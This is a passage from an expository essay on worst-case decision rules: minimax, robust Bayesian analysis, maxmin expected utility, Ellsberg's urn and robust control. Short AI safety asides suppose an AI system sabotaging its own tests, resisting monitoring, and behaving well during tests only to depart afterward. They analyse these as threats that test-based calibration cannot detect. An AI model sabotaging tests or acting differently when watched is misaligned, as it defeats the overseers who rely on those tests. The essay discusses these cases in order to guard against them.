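Another of Wald's examples is more favorable to minimax. Suppose each trial can give any number from 0 to 1, and the statistician knows nothing else about the distribution. Adding 5 to the total and dividing by 110 is still the minimax estimate of the mean. The uncertainty set has grown from a one-parameter family to every distribution on the interval, but the maximum risk is the same because, for a given mean, the variance is largest when every result is 0 or 1. A very large uncertainty set therefore need not raise the maximum risk if a known limit,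 here the range from 0 to 1, restricts how much any distribution in the set can increase it.

### Robust Bayesian analysis

Many statisticians have some prior knowledge but cannot express it as a single exact distribution. For example, an expert might think a quantity is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a 50% chance of lying between −1 and 1. A normal distribution fits this opinion, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which gives extreme values much more probability.

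If a measurement with a standard error of 1 comes out at 1, the normal and Cauchy priors give similar estimates, 0.69 and 0.52. If the measurement is 10, they give 6.9 and 9.8, and the expert's opinion isn't enough to determine which is right.

Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst uses a set of priors instead of one and reports the range of conclusions they produce. Bose's *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* calls a conclusion robust if this range is small. Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987) quotes a stricter standard from Berger, under which an answer is good only if every reasonable prior and every reasonable model of the data would lead to roughly the same answer.

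When a set of priors gives only a range of conclusions, statisticians can use *gamma-minimax*, named after the Greek letter that denotes the set, to decide what to do. They find each procedure's highest average risk across the set and choose the procedure for which this is lowest.

*Γ-Minimax* (Vidakovic, 2000) places the rule between the Bayesian and minimax approaches. If the set of priors contains only one, each procedure has a single average risk, and the rule selects the Bayes procedure. If the set contains every possible prior, it includes priors that assign all their probability to one parameter value, so a procedure's highest average risk equals its highest risk, and the rule is Wald's minimax.

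Sets of priors between these extremes can avoid the problem in the binomial example. If every prior in the set assigns probability 1 to *θ* being at most 0.1, the sample proportion's highest average risk is 0.0009, less than half that of (*X* + 5)/110. Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that the maxmin expected utility rule of the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler is similar to gamma-minimax.

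### Contamination sets

One common way to build a set of priors is to start from a best-guess prior *π*₀ and let a fixed share *ε* of it be wrong in any way. The set then contains every mixture (1 − *ε*)*π*₀ + *εq*, where *q* can be any distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how far conclusions can vary across such a set.

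If the best-guess prior gives an action a 0.01 probability of causing a disaster with a loss of 100, the expected loss is 1. Now suppose that any distribution can replace 5 percent of the prior. In the worst case, that distribution gives disaster a probability of 1, so the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595 and the expected loss is 5.95. In the best case, it gives disaster a probability of 0, and the overall probability is 0.0095.

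These numbers seem reasonable for a cautious person. But if the loss is a million, the worst-case expected loss is 59,500, and 50,000 of it comes from the contamination. Better evidence for the best guess hardly helps, because cutting its probability of disaster from 0.01 to one in a billion still leaves an expected loss of about 50,000. Someone who can avoid the disaster by doing nothing will refuse any action with a benefit smaller than that. An imaginative person can connect most actions to some enormous disaster, so the rule ends up forbidding nearly everything.

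To allow an action worth 1, the decision-maker would have to reduce the contaminated share below one in a million. The decision then depends almost entirely on a number that someone chose to represent a vague doubt. The rule is less restrictive when doing nothing could lead to the same disaster, because both options then share that worst case and the benefit can decide between them.

Wald mentions another way to handle errors of very different kinds, such as those that cause deaths and those that cost money. The statistician can limit the probability of the serious error and choose among the procedures that stay within that limit. With this contamination set, though, any limit below 5 percent rules out the same actions, however small the best-guess probability is.

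Data can narrow the range only if the tests can detect the feared possibility. Suppose the disaster happens only if a machine has a defect. Each test catches nine out of ten defective machines, independently of the other tests, and never fails a sound one. After the machine passes two tests, the highest probability of a defect in the set falls from 5.95 percent to about 0.06 percent. But if there may also be a kind of defect that the tests cannot detect, then in the worst case the whole 5 percent goes to that defect, and the highest probability stays at about 5 percent however many tests the machine passes.

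Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe a more general conflict between learning and robustness that arises when analysts look for the worst prior after seeing the data. Tightly restricting how probable the models can make those data keeps the conclusions robust but prevents learning. Relaxing the restriction allows learning but makes the conclusions brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can alter them greatly.

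Timing matters here, as it did in the example of the burglar and the guard. In gamma-minimax, the worst prior is chosen before the data are seen, so it has to give a high loss on average over all the samples that might occur. When analysts search for the worst prior after seeing the data, they can fit it to the one sample they observed.

### Nature is not malevolent

Wald admitted that nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to do badly. But since the statistician does not know nature's choice, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature did want this. He added that game theory is useful even to people who reject this attitude, because it helps to prove that, under general conditions, for every procedure that is not a Bayes procedure there is a Bayes procedure that beats it.

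In *Statistical decision functions*, a review of Wald's book, Robbins (1951) called this theorem the book's main interest for readers indifferent to minimax. He doubted that minimax procedures themselves would matter much, and found it hard to believe that the minimax estimate of a proportion was superior. He described relying on a known prior as extreme optimism and treating nature as an enemy as extreme pessimism. He thought most statisticians would have vague feelings about which parameter values are common and would need some way to use them. Robust Bayesian analysis tries to provide a way to use such feelings.

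Savage gives an example in which pessimism makes evidence useless. Someone has a ladder that may be defective, and can use it or buy a new one.

| | Ladder is defective | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 |
| Use the old ladder | −10 | 1 |

Under maxmin, the owner buys the new ladder. Suppose the owner can run a free test that is right 99 percent of the time, and uses the old ladder only if the ladder passes. If the old ladder is defective, the expected payoff of this procedure is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09, which is slightly worse than −1. Under maxmin, the owner therefore still buys a new ladder, whatever the test shows. Savage considered this absurd and proposed minimizing the largest regret instead.

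The regret from using a defective ladder is 9, and the regret from replacing a sound one is 2. An owner who follows the test has an expected regret of 0.09 if the ladder is defective and 0.02 if it is sound. An owner who always buys a new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one is sound. Minimax regret therefore favors following the test.

A prediction problem from Hodges and Lehmann shows the same difference. After seeing 100 tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is *θ*, someone names a probability *q* that the next toss will be heads. The fine is (1 − *q*)² if it is heads and *q*² if it is tails, so the expected fine is (*q* − *θ*)² + *θ*(1 − *θ*). A person who minimizes the largest expected fine always answers one half, even after 100 heads. Nobody can avoid the second term, so the regret is (*q* − *θ*)². Minimizing the largest regret gives the answer (*X* + 5)/110, where *X* is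 the number of heads seen.

Savage is usually credited with minimax regret, and Wald credited him in conversation, but Savage thought he deserved little of the credit. In the problems Wald treated as typical, the right decision for each parameter value has zero loss, so loss and regret are the same. Savage had assumed the idea was Wald's until Wald told him otherwise. Savage avoided the word "regret", which he found too emotional, and called the quantity "loss".

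Regret makes the rule less pessimistic, but it does not fully answer the objection. An exact estimate of a proportion has no loss, so regret equals loss and (*X* + 5)/110 also minimizes the largest regret. It is still a poor choice when *θ* is probably near 0 or 1. Savage also imagined someone offering an even bet in the early 1950s that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone would have bet against the change.

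The statistician Herman Chernoff found a different problem, which is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. The following payoffs illustrate it.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Option B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Option C | 0 | 9 | – | 8 |

If the decision-maker must pick either A or B outright, minimax regret selects A. If C is also available, it selects B. Savage compared this to a shopper who hears that the butcher has goose and therefore buys duck instead of chicken. He defended the rule by saying that nobody claims it finds the best option, only that it is sometimes practical when people cannot say what is best.

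Savage defended minimax regret mainly for cases where the largest regret is small compared with the losses other options might bring, which often happens when data is cheap. He also interpreted the worst case without assuming that nature is hostile. In his example, two people must bet jointly on which side won a large vote. One is convinced that the result was 55 to 45 percent in favor, and the other that it was 55 to 45 against. They can first look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. If they agree in advance to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample, each thinks the chance of losing is about 0.0008.

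In this example, the set of priors consists of real people's opinions, and the worst case is the expected loss of whoever expects to lose most. Both people can accept the bet without changing their minds about the vote. But Savage grew less sympathetic to minimax, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### What carries over to AI safety

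In worst-case arguments about AI safety, as in Wald's theory, the decision-maker chooses a procedure before knowing the true state of the world. AI developers are in the same position as the buyer of the manufactured lot. They choose a training method, a set of tests and a plan for responding to the results before they know what kind of system they will get. When safety researchers ask whether this procedure would work even if training produced a misaligned system, they are asking about its risk at one point in the parameter space.

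Wald assumes that the statistician knows the parameter space, a set that contains the true value. A proportion must lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee for (*X* + 5)/110 covers every possible value. But safety researchers have no similar list of the systems that training might produce, and they do not know how likely each system would be to pass each test. Without the list and these probabilities, they cannot calculate a maximum risk or find a least favorable prior.

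A contamination set does not solve this problem, because its free 5 percent can be assigned only to possibilities that someone has already included. In the machine example, an analyst who had never thought of undetectable defects would have reported a worst-case probability of 0.06 percent instead of 5 percent.

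## Maxmin expected utility under ambiguity

Economists arrived at nearly the same rule as gamma-minimax by studying how people choose when they don't know the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets that many people rank in a way no probability distribution can explain. In the 1980s Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out exactly which patterns of choice are equivalent to maximizing the minimum expected utility over a set of priors.

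### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and a bet pays a prize if the ball is one of the colors specified in the bet.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

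Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single distribution fits both choices, because the first requires P(red) > P(black) and the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red).

Maxmin fits both choices if the set of priors covers every possible composition of the urn. The urn might hold no black balls, so the worst-case chance is 0 for black, compared with 1/3 for red. It might hold no yellow balls, so the worst-case chance is 1/3 for red or yellow, compared with 2/3 for black or yellow. The worst composition differs from bet to bet, so no single pessimistic belief could produce the same choices.

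A smaller set of priors would produce the same choices. If the priors allow only 20 to 40 black balls, the worst-case chance is 2/9 for black and 5/9 for red or yellow, so maxmin still favors red in one choice and black or yellow in the other. An observer who sees only these two choices can't tell which set the person is using.

### The representation theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in final form in 1989, consider a person who ranks *acts*. An act gives an outcome for each state of the world, and the outcome can itself be a lottery with known odds. They prove that the person's ranking satisfies a short list of axioms if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a set of priors *C* such that the person ranks each act *f* by

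*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of the expected value of *u*(*f*) under *P*.

The set of priors is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). Adding averages does not change the minimum, because an average of two priors never gives a lower expected utility than both of them. If the set must be closed and convex, and the person is not indifferent between all options, the person's choices determine the set uniquely.

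Several of the axioms are standard. The person can compare any two acts, the comparisons are transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two axioms replace the *independence* axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns mixtures of acts. A half-and-half mixture of two acts uses a fair coin to decide which act pays. Under independence, someone who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* and *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*, whatever *h* is.

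Ellsberg's choices violate independence. Let *h* be the bet on yellow. An equal mixture of the bets on red and yellow wins with half the probability that the ball is red or yellow, which is 1/6 in the worst case. An equal mixture of the bets on black and yellow wins with probability 1/3, whatever the urn holds. Someone who follows maxmin prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, but therefore reverses that preference when each is mixed with *h*.

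*Certainty independence* keeps the requirement only when *h* gives the same outcome in every state. Mixing with such an act rescales expected utility in the same way under every prior, so the worst prior stays the worst and the ranking does not change. The axiom permits the reversal above because the priors that make black less likely make yellow more likely. It does not permit people to become more cautious merely because the stakes are higher. Hill finds it reasonable to demand more confidence in a belief when more depends on it, and describes rules in which the set of priors grows with the stakes.

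*Uncertainty aversion* requires that if a person finds two acts equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either one. The bets on black and on yellow each have a worst-case chance of 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a chance of 1/3. The axiom permits the person to value this hedge, much as the guard with two doors gained by tossing a coin. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) note in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* that if such hedges never make a person better off, the set contains a single prior and the person maximizes expected utility.

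The proof constructs the set from the person's choices:

1. Give each act the utility of a constant outcome that the person finds equally good. This is the act's value, *V*.
2. Certainty independence implies that if every utility in an act rises by some amount, *V* rises by that amount, and that if every utility doubles, *V* doubles. Uncertainty aversion implies that *V* of a mixture is at least the average of the separate values.
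3. For each act, these properties guarantee a prior under which the act's expected utility equals its value, while every other act's expected utility is at least as high as its own value.
4. Collect these priors, add their averages and the boundary, and call the result *C*.

For the bet on black, step 3 gives a prior under which the urn holds as few black balls as the person's choices allow. A prior enters the set because the choices require it, and Gilboa and Schmeidler do not check at any step whether the evidence supports it.

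### Why the theorem is not a safety guarantee

The theorem represents preferences. People whose choices satisfy the axioms act as if they were minimizing over a set of priors, but they may never have thought about such a set and need not believe that anything in the world is hostile. Nehring (2016) argues that a representation theorem describes behavior compactly but cannot explain it, because one cannot formally infer the reasons behind choices from the choices alone.

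The set of priors in maxmin expected utility is hard to interpret because its size can reflect both a person's beliefs and their attitude to uncertainty. Hill describes an urn that contains only black and white balls in an unknown proportion. If a person's set includes every proportion, they would rather bet on black from another urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones, which seems far too cautious. Someone whose set runs only from 0.4 to 0.6 would prefer the unknown urn. They may have evidence about the urn or may just mind uncertainty less, but we can't tell which from their choices. When two people have the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when that person's set contains the other's.

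Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a different reading, in which the set contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. Maxmin then becomes Wald's criterion. The axioms do not establish this reading, so anyone who adopts it needs separate grounds for thinking that the set includes every possible distribution.

The minimum expected utility *V* is a safety guarantee only if the true distribution belongs to *C*. In that case, the act's true expected utility cannot be below *V*, because the minimum of a set is no higher than any of its members. A person can leave the true distribution out of *C* without violating any axiom. For example, someone whose priors allow 20 to 40 black balls values the bet on black as a 2/9 chance of the prize, but if the urn actually holds five black balls, the chance is 1/18.

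An AI developer could satisfy every maxmin axiom with a single prior that gives zero probability to the system sabotaging its own tests. The developer's choices would be consistent but would offer no protection against sabotage. When safety researchers say that a monitoring scheme works even if the system resists it, they are making a claim about what the system can do. One successful act of sabotage would refute that claim, but it could not refute a preference.

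### Less extreme rules

Several other rules use a set of priors without relying entirely on its worst member. Hurwicz's rule can do this by putting weight η on the lowest expected utility in the set and 1 − η on the highest. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black is then worth (1 − η) × 2/3, which is below red's 1/3 if η is above one half. The same threshold applies to the other two bets, so anyone with η above one half makes Ellsberg's choices.

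Hurwicz's rule can also fit behavior that maxmin cannot. Hill reports that when an urn has ten possible colors instead of two, people tend to prefer the unknown urn to one with known, equal proportions. Suppose η is 0.7 and the set includes every composition. A bet on one color from the unknown urn then scores 0.3 whether there are two colors or ten, which is worse than a known chance of 1/2 but better than a known chance of 1/10. Because the rule drops uncertainty aversion, it is consistent with people seeking ambiguity when the known odds are poor.

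The *smooth ambiguity* rule, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, assigns a probability to each prior. The decision-maker calculates an act's expected utility under every prior, applies a curved function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values using those probabilities. If φ flattens as utility rises, priors under which the act does badly count for more than their probability alone would imply.

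Suppose someone thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root. A bet on black scores the average of √(2/3) and 0, or about 0.41, while a bet on red scores √(1/3), or about 0.58. A bet on red or yellow scores 0.79, and a bet on black or yellow scores 0.82. The rule reproduces Ellsberg's choices, although the person thinks black and red are equally likely on average.

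This rule separates the decision-maker's beliefs, represented by the probabilities over priors, from their attitude to ambiguity, represented by the shape of φ. But it requires them to assign probabilities to the priors, and someone who cannot put a probability on a disaster may be no better able to put one on each theory of how it would happen. Larry Epstein raised other difficulties in 2009 with three thought experiments. In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Mukerji, Klibanoff and Marinacci reply that one of them counts equally against many other models and that the other two show strengths of their model.

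Under *maximality*, a weaker rule, one option beats another only if it has a higher expected utility under every prior, and an option is maximal if no other option beats it. In Ellsberg's urn, betting on black is better than betting on red if there are 60 black balls and worse if there are none, so both bets are maximal and the rule does not choose between them. Truman Bewley, who developed a version of this rule in economics, suggested that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior. An AI developer's decision would then depend on whether the status quo is releasing a system or holding it back.

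Maxmin can also settle the cases that maximality leaves open. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010), by Gilboa, Schmeidler and two other economists, gives axioms under which a person uses the same set of priors for both rules. If one of two options has higher expected utility under every prior, the person prefers it. Otherwise, they prefer the option with the higher worst-case expected utility.

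### The dispute over refusing information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because each person chooses once and learns nothing. When people receive information, the same preferences lead to behavior that most economists would call irrational. Their argument applies to all models that treat aversion to ambiguity as a rational taste, not just maxmin.

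One of their examples can be restated with Ellsberg's urn and a prize worth 10. A person must bet either that the drawn ball is red or yellow, or that it is black or yellow. Yellow wins either way, so the choice matters only if the ball is red or black. Before the person chooses, a referee offers to reveal whether the ball is yellow.

A person who declines the offer bets on black or yellow, which is worth 6.67 in the worst case. A person who accepts and hears that the ball is not yellow updates each prior by Bayes' rule. The chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Under maxmin, the person now prefers to bet on red, so accepting the offer gives the same payoffs as a bet on red or yellow. Before the answer is heard, that bet is worth 3.33 in the worst case. A person who foresees this would pay up to 3.33 not to hear the answer.

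Someone who doesn't foresee this change in preference can do worse. They might turn down a free bet on red or yellow and pay a small fee to choose between red and black after the referee says whether the ball is yellow, because they plan to pick black. When they hear that the ball is not yellow, they pick red instead, so they have paid for a bet they could have had for free.

People can avoid this by sticking to their original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that they may then respond to *sunk costs*, money they have spent and cannot recover. Suppose a person will bet on red or black after learning whether the ball is yellow. Yellow pays nothing unless the person first buys an option that makes it pay 10.

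- **The option costs 3.** Buying it and planning to bet on black is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67 in the worst case. Doing without it and betting on red is worth 3.33. The person buys the option and, if the ball is not yellow, bets on black.
- **The option costs 4.** Buying it is worth only 2.67, so the person does without it. If the ball is not yellow, they bet on red.

In both cases the person has learned the same fact and faces the same remaining bets, but their choice depends on an earlier payment that no longer matters. Some economists have proposed ways of updating beliefs that make the planned choice look best at each stage, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs would then depend on plans as well as facts.

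In a reply, *Two out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) accepts that a person may decline information but denies that they dislike it. If they could commit in advance to betting on black, hearing from the referee would do no harm. They decline to hear from the referee in order to keep control over their later choice.

Siniscalchi supports this with a second example, in which information is useful. Without the referee, the person must choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins only on black, and the better of these is worth 3.33 in the worst case. With the referee's help and a binding plan, the person could bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black otherwise, which is worth 6.67, or 3.33 more. Without a binding plan, they would switch from black to red and the value would fall back to 3.33, so the information would be worth nothing to them.

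A theory that allows every attitude toward ambiguity must accept either that people sometimes abandon their plans or that their choices depend on more than what can still happen. Siniscalchi thinks which of these a theorist prefers is a matter of taste. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had compared someone who would abandon their plans to a smoker who throws away cigarettes to resist a later craving. They find the smoker reasonable, because a craving is a physical fact, but think that someone who dislikes the results of their own way of modeling uncertainty should change the model. Siniscalchi answers that the person has already had the chance to reconsider and still has these preferences.

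Siniscalchi's reply explains the refusal, but the missed information is still a loss. Wald's statistician avoids it by choosing a complete procedure before any data arrive. A safety team can do the same by fixing in advance how it will respond to each test result. Another free test then cannot leave the team worse off, because it can always plan to ignore the result, whereas a team that decides afresh after each test might end up worse off.

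In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that when people lack the information to form a prior, it is more rational to admit this than to pretend to have one. As an everyday example, Gilboa and Marinacci entered the details of a fictional 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators and got estimates of ten-year heart disease risk that ranged from 25 to 53 percent. A Bayesian can pick any number in this range and remain consistent, but consistency gives no reason for picking it. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein agree that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

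Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a different explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so people learn to distrust bets with unknown odds. They then apply this habit to an urn that nobody is manipulating. As evidence, Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy. Among subjects who correctly combined the probabilities in a two-stage lottery, 96 percent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 percent of those who did not were averse to it. This fits the idea that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, but it does not show that the mistake comes from experience with opponents.

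Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider caution an error when nobody can influence the odds, but sensible when a better-informed opponent can. They would model the case with an opponent as a game, in which the right amount of caution depends on what the opponent knows, wants and can do. A developer facing a possibly misaligned system would then have good reason to be cautious, even without being averse to ambiguity itself.

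## Robust control and opponents with a limited budget

Control engineers decide in advance what an imagined opponent can do and what penalty it incurs for doing it. They design *controllers*, such as autopilots, which measure how a machine is behaving and adjust its inputs. They call the machine and its surroundings the *plant*. For years the standard method was to choose the controller that minimized expected cost. Many engineers began designing for the worst case after learning that these controllers could fail when the model of the plant was only slightly wrong.

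### Doyle's result

The standard method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, applies when the plant follows linear equations, the noise is normally distributed, and the cost is a sum of squared errors and squared control effort. The controller estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements, then chooses the input as if that estimate were exact. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

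A *stability margin* is the largest mistake in the model that the system can tolerate before its errors grow instead of dying out. When the controller can measure the whole state exactly, the optimal controller keeps the plant stable even if the plant responds only half as strongly as the model predicts. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," settled an open question by showing that no such guarantee survives when the controller has to estimate the state.

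His proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let *q* be the weight on errors relative to control effort, and let *σ* be the strength of the noise the designer expects. Define *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). The system is unstable if the plant's response exceeds the model's prediction by a fraction greater than 1/(*fd*). This fraction is about 6 percent when *q* and *σ* are close to zero, 0.7 percent when both are 96, and about 0.01 percent when both are 9,996.

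Assuming stronger noise as a precaution therefore makes the controller more fragile, although Doyle noted that engineers often did this to make a design less sensitive. Extra pessimism helps only if it concerns the part of the model that might be wrong. Doyle suggested adding certain other kinds of fictitious noise when designing the estimator, and engineers later developed methods that restore much of the lost margin.

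The problem still affects real designs. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers with the hand-tuned controller used at the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. Every LQG controller that did better than the hand-tuned one on both measures of performance tolerated too little delay. Learning does not remove the problem either. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version of Doyle's example in which a 0.07 percent increase in the plant's response causes instability, and a learning method that succeeds in minimizing the expected cost would arrive at the same controller. According to *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026), no uniform margin exists for controllers that act at discrete times, even if they can measure the whole state.

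### The H-infinity game

In *H-infinity control*, the engineer makes no assumption about how likely each disturbance is. The *energy* of a signal is the square of its size, added up over time. The H-infinity norm is the square root of the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, where the output combines errors and control effort. An H-infinity controller makes this norm as small as possible.

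For example, suppose a quantity *x* should stay at zero. A disturbance *w* pushes it away, and the controller pushes back with force *kx*. The running cost is *x*² + (*kx*)². Under a steady push, *x* settles at *w*/*k*, where the two forces cancel. The cost is then *w*²/*k*² + *w*². The ratio of cost to disturbance energy is 1 + 1/*k*², and no other disturbance produces a higher ratio. If the disturbance is instead random noise of unit strength, the average cost is (1 + *k*²)/(2*k*).

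| Controller strength *k* | Worst ratio of cost to disturbance energy | Average cost under random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 5.05 |

The controller with *k* = 1 has the lowest average cost. Raising *k* to 10 roughly halves the worst ratio but makes the average cost five times as high. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) reports that H-infinity methods often perform drastically worse under ordinary random disturbances, and presents controllers designed for a mixture of random and worst-case ones.

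Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, describes the same problem as a game. The opponent knows the plant's state and can push as hard as it likes, but it incurs a penalty of *γ*² for each unit of energy it uses. In the example with *k* = 2, it can cause at most 1.25 units of cost per unit of energy. If the penalty is above 1.25, the opponent does worse by disturbing a plant at rest than by leaving it alone. If the penalty is lower, it would push without limit. The lowest penalty at which some controller can prevent this is the square of the best achievable H-infinity norm. The guarantee covers every disturbance with the same energy, hostile or not. With *k* = 2, 4 units of disturbance energy can cause a cost of at most 5.

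The disturbance can also represent mistakes in the model. QuantEcon's economics lecture *Robustness* lists missing state variables, parameters that change over time and neglected nonlinearities as examples of such mistakes. An opponent that reacts to the state can make the system behave like one with different dynamics. For example, if it pushes with force 0.5*x* against a controller with *k* = 2, the system behaves as if *k* were 1.5.

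Tedrake says that people who favor robust control doubt that anyone can write down the true distribution of disturbances, and are not necessarily pessimists. They find it more practical to promise that a drone will not crash while gusts stay below 35 miles per hour. He also thinks robotics and machine learning are "perhaps destined to reinvent many of" these tools. This remark is closer to the charge of rediscovery than Perrier's or Recht's complaints are, though Tedrake was not writing about AI safety.

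### A price on distorting the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control for people who distrust their own models of the economy. The decision-maker starts with a *reference model* *P*₀, a single best guess. An imaginary opponent replaces it with a worse distribution *P*, but incurs a penalty of *θ* for each unit of *relative entropy* between the two. Relative entropy is the average of log(*P*/*P*₀) under *P*. It measures how far *P* departs from *P*₀ and is zero only if the two are the same.

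An act with utility *u* is then worth

*V* = the minimum, over all *P*, of [the expected value of *u* under *P* + *θ* × the relative entropy of *P* from *P*₀].

The opponent's best reply multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−*u*/*θ*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Hansen and Sargent, in the textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, call this exponential tilting. It gives the formula

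*V* = −*θ* log E[exp(−*u*/*θ*)],

where E is the average under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives a 0.01 probability of losing 100 and a 0.99 probability of losing nothing. At *θ* = 50, the opponent multiplies the weight on the loss by *e*², or about 7.39, raising it from 0.01 to about 0.0739. Dividing by the total weight of 1.0639 gives a probability of about 0.07. The value is −50 × log(1.0639), or about −3.1.

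| *θ* | Opponent's probability of the loss | Expected payoff under that probability | Opponent's payment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.01 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 50 | 0.07 | −6.9 | 3.8 | −3.1 |
| 20 | 0.60 | −60.0 | 41.9 | −18.1 |
| 10 | 0.996 | −99.6 | 45.6 | −54.0 |

The payment does not make anyone richer. It gives far-fetched distortions less influence on the decision.

This rule becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. At *θ* = 50, increasing the loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the value from −3.1 to about −770, nearly 250 times as bad. Maxmin expected utility cannot behave this way because it satisfies the axiom of certainty independence. Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues weakened that axiom in 2006 to allow a wider class of preferences that includes Hansen and Sargent's. In a journal article with the same title as their chapter, Hansen and Sargent (2023) argue that the weaker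 axioms represent doubts about a prior, whereas they had been concerned that the statistical model itself was wrong. They reformulate the theory to cover both kinds of doubt.

The decision-maker can also give the opponent a fixed budget of relative entropy instead of penalizing its use. The distributions within the budget form a set of priors, and the decision rule is maxmin expected utility over that set. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) connects the two versions. In the example with a loss of 100, a penalty of 50 per unit leads the opponent to use about 0.077 units of relative entropy, so a fixed budget of that size gives the loss the same probability, 0.07.

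The two versions give different results when the loss changes. If the loss rises to a million, an opponent with a budget of 0.077 still cannot push its probability above 0.07, while an opponent penalized 50 per unit makes the loss practically certain. The choice between a penalty and a budget can therefore matter more than the exact size of either.

### Setting the price by what data could reveal

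A decision-maker needs some reason to choose one *θ* over another. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use the statistical theory of detection to work out how much error in a model someone should fear, given the data they have. The decision-maker should worry about distortions that the data could easily have failed to reveal. The usual procedure is:

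1. Choose a value of *θ* and find the opponent's worst-case model.
2. Simulate many data records as long as the real one, half from the reference model and half from the worst-case model.
3. For each record, pick the model that makes it more probable.
4. Count how often this pick is wrong. The result is the *detection-error probability*. It is 50 percent if the models are identical, and close to zero if the data nearly always tell them apart.
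5. Adjust *θ* until this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 10 percent.

Suppose the decision-maker in the example has records of 50 similar occasions. At *θ* = 50, the probability of the loss is 1 percent under the reference model and about 7 percent under the worst-case model, and the test picks the worst-case model if the loss occurred at least twice. The test is wrong for about 9 percent of records from the reference model and 13 percent of those from the worst-case model, so the detection-error probability is 11 percent. With 200 occasions, the detection-error probability falls below 1 percent, and the decision-maker should raise *θ*.

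At *θ* = 10, data from a single occasion would be enough to tell the models apart more than 99 percent of the time. That setting is therefore too pessimistic for almost anyone who has relevant data.

The procedure assumes that past occasions resemble the next one. If an AI system follows the reference model during tests and departs from it only afterward, the test records look the same under both models. The detection-error probability then stays at 50 percent however long the tests run, so the procedure gives no reason to stop lowering *θ*.

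### What the reference model rules out

The opponent can only reweight outcomes that the reference model already allows, however low *θ* is. Hansen and Sargent write each alternative distribution as the reference distribution multiplied by some factor, so an event with probability zero under the reference model keeps probability zero. Giving it even a small probability would make the relative entropy infinite, which rules this out for every positive *θ*. As *θ* falls toward zero, the value approaches the worst payoff that has positive probability under the reference model. If the loss of 100 has probability zero under that model, the value is 0 at every *θ*.

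This makes the rule extremely sensitive to whether the modeler included a disaster at all. Take a loss of one million and *θ* = 50:

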